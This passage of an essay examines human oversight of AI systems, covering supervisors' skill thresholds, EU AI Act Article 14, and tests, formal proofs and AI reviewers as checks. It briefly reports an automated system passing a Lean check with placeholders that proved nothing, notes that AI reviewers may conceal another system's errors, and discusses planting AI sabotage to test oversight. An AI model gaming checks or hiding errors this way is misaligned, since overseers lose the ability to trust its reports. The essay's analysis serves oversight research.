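Lin and colleagues say that a supervisor needs to be able to verify results, reconstruct the reasoning behind them, and recognise when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. She doesn't need to be able to do all the work herself. A software developer may forget a programming language's exact syntax, but she must be able to reason about how the program can fail and which conditions must always hold. A doctor may rely on AI for diagnosis, but must be able to list the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms,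 spot contradictions, and tell when to refer the case to someone else.

The threshold differs from automation bias, which is about how people behave when making a decision. Someone may check every answer carefully and still not know enough to recover from an unusual failure. Warning them not to trust the machine wouldn't help, but it might help to check regularly what they can do without AI, as Lin and colleagues recommend.

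They also claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold rather than decline steadily. Their argument is plausible but rests on no measurement of such a collapse. A steady decline could look just as sudden, because routine work would hide it until the first serious anomaly. Either way, the advice to employers is to test people before the anomaly. But the threshold has no set value, and the right level for a developer won't be right for a doctor, so someone has to set it for each role.

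The software developer Geoffrey Litt offers a more practical standard, "understand to participate", which means understanding code well enough to keep contributing as an agent develops it (reported in Willison, 2026). Developers can test themselves every day by trying to suggest the next change and say what it would affect. The standard is probably higher than supervision requires, since someone may be able to recognise a dangerous change without being able to propose a good one. But it could be too low in an emergency, when the developer has to work without the agent.

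The European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, in a way that enables human overseers to understand their relevant capacities and limitations. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

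These duties do not yet apply. The new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't specify how deeply or require anyone to test their understanding. A provider could supply excellent instructions to an overseer who has four seconds for each case. The article probably wouldn't cover an AI company's internal research agents, because it concerns high-risk systems that a provider supplies for use. It gives overseers a legal basis for demanding better tools, but regulators will need to look at what overseers can do in practice to know whether those tools are enough.

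### Checking without understanding

Some people argue that human understanding is the wrong thing to preserve, because nobody needs to understand a machine's work if something reliable checks it, just as passengers don't need to understand an aircraft. Some AI companies are moving in this direction. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, has described a final stage of AI adoption in which AI starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents running, and people step in only for exceptions. In July 2026 he placed Anthropic one stage before that.

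Some evidence supports the argument. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell and automated review grew, but the company didn't undo a larger share of its changes. Whether people can safely rely on a check depends on what it covers and the assumptions built into it.

| Check | What it covers | What it assumes | Who judges whether the specification is right |
|---|---|---|---|
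| Tests | The cases that somebody included | These resemble real use, and the agent hasn't tailored its work to them | Whoever approves the tests |
| Formal proof | Every case within the formal statement | The premises are true and the proof checker works | People who can read the statement and know the subject |
| Review by another AI system | Anything the reviewer looks for, including problems nobody listed | It doesn't share the first system's mistakes or help conceal them | Whoever instructs the reviewer |

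Tests are easy to repeat, and a person can often understand a test without reading the code it runs. They work well for routine tasks with clear right answers. But if the same agent writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that misinterprets a request as an instruction to delete every old file could write a test that confirms every old file is gone.

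A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can do. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A useless program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no names out of order. To rule that program out, somebody has to know that the specification should also require the output to contain exactly the names in the input.

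In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that AI systems should state the claims that matter most for important decisions in a form that software can check. He acknowledges that a valid proof may rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. His main example is Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it in terms other mathematicians could use.

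Two teams then tried to put the disproof into Lean, a language that lets software check each step. The first team used an automated system. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that the software accepted but that proved nothing. The second team succeeded, but only by assuming the two deepest results the argument needed. Someone who saw only that the software had accepted the file would miss both problems. Park is arguing for public funding of mathematics, so he has a reason to stress the need for mathematicians, but the Lean attempts are good evidence for his point.

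AI reviewers are more flexible than tests or proofs. For example, they can object when a vague request doesn't specify what to do with shared files. They are also fast enough to read everything. But they may make the same mistakes as the system they review. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's changes contain a serious error and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of such errors, so that one change in 1,000 contains an error that gets through. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those, the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000.

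Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves that it is adequate. Nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, so a fairer approach is to measure both. They discuss a proposal to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. If AI reviewers caught far more planted sabotage than people did, relying on people for that task would be hard to justify. But somebody would still have to understand the reviewing system well enough to know what kinds of sabotage the exercise had left out.

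Lin and colleagues raise the different objection that even a system that is always right would leave people less prepared. This matters if people may one day have to take over, or decide whether to stop the system. It matters much less for tasks such as sorting names, where failure does little harm and another system can take over.

The case for checking machine output without understanding it is strong when people can state exactly what they want, the check is independent of the system that did the work, and they can reverse any mistakes. It is weak for a new research programme or a request like "clean up the test folder", where people are still working out what they want. Either way, people need to understand the specification and know what the check doesn't cover, even if they never read the code.

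This could make the reviewer's job much more manageable. If a 300-line specification described an hour's work by the ten agents, she could read it in 45 minutes at her usual speed and spend the rest of the hour sampling the code. She might need much longer, because noticing a missing requirement is harder than reading the ones on the page. If the specification didn't say that the recordings must be kept, a program that deletes them could satisfy the tests, the proof and the AI reviewer.
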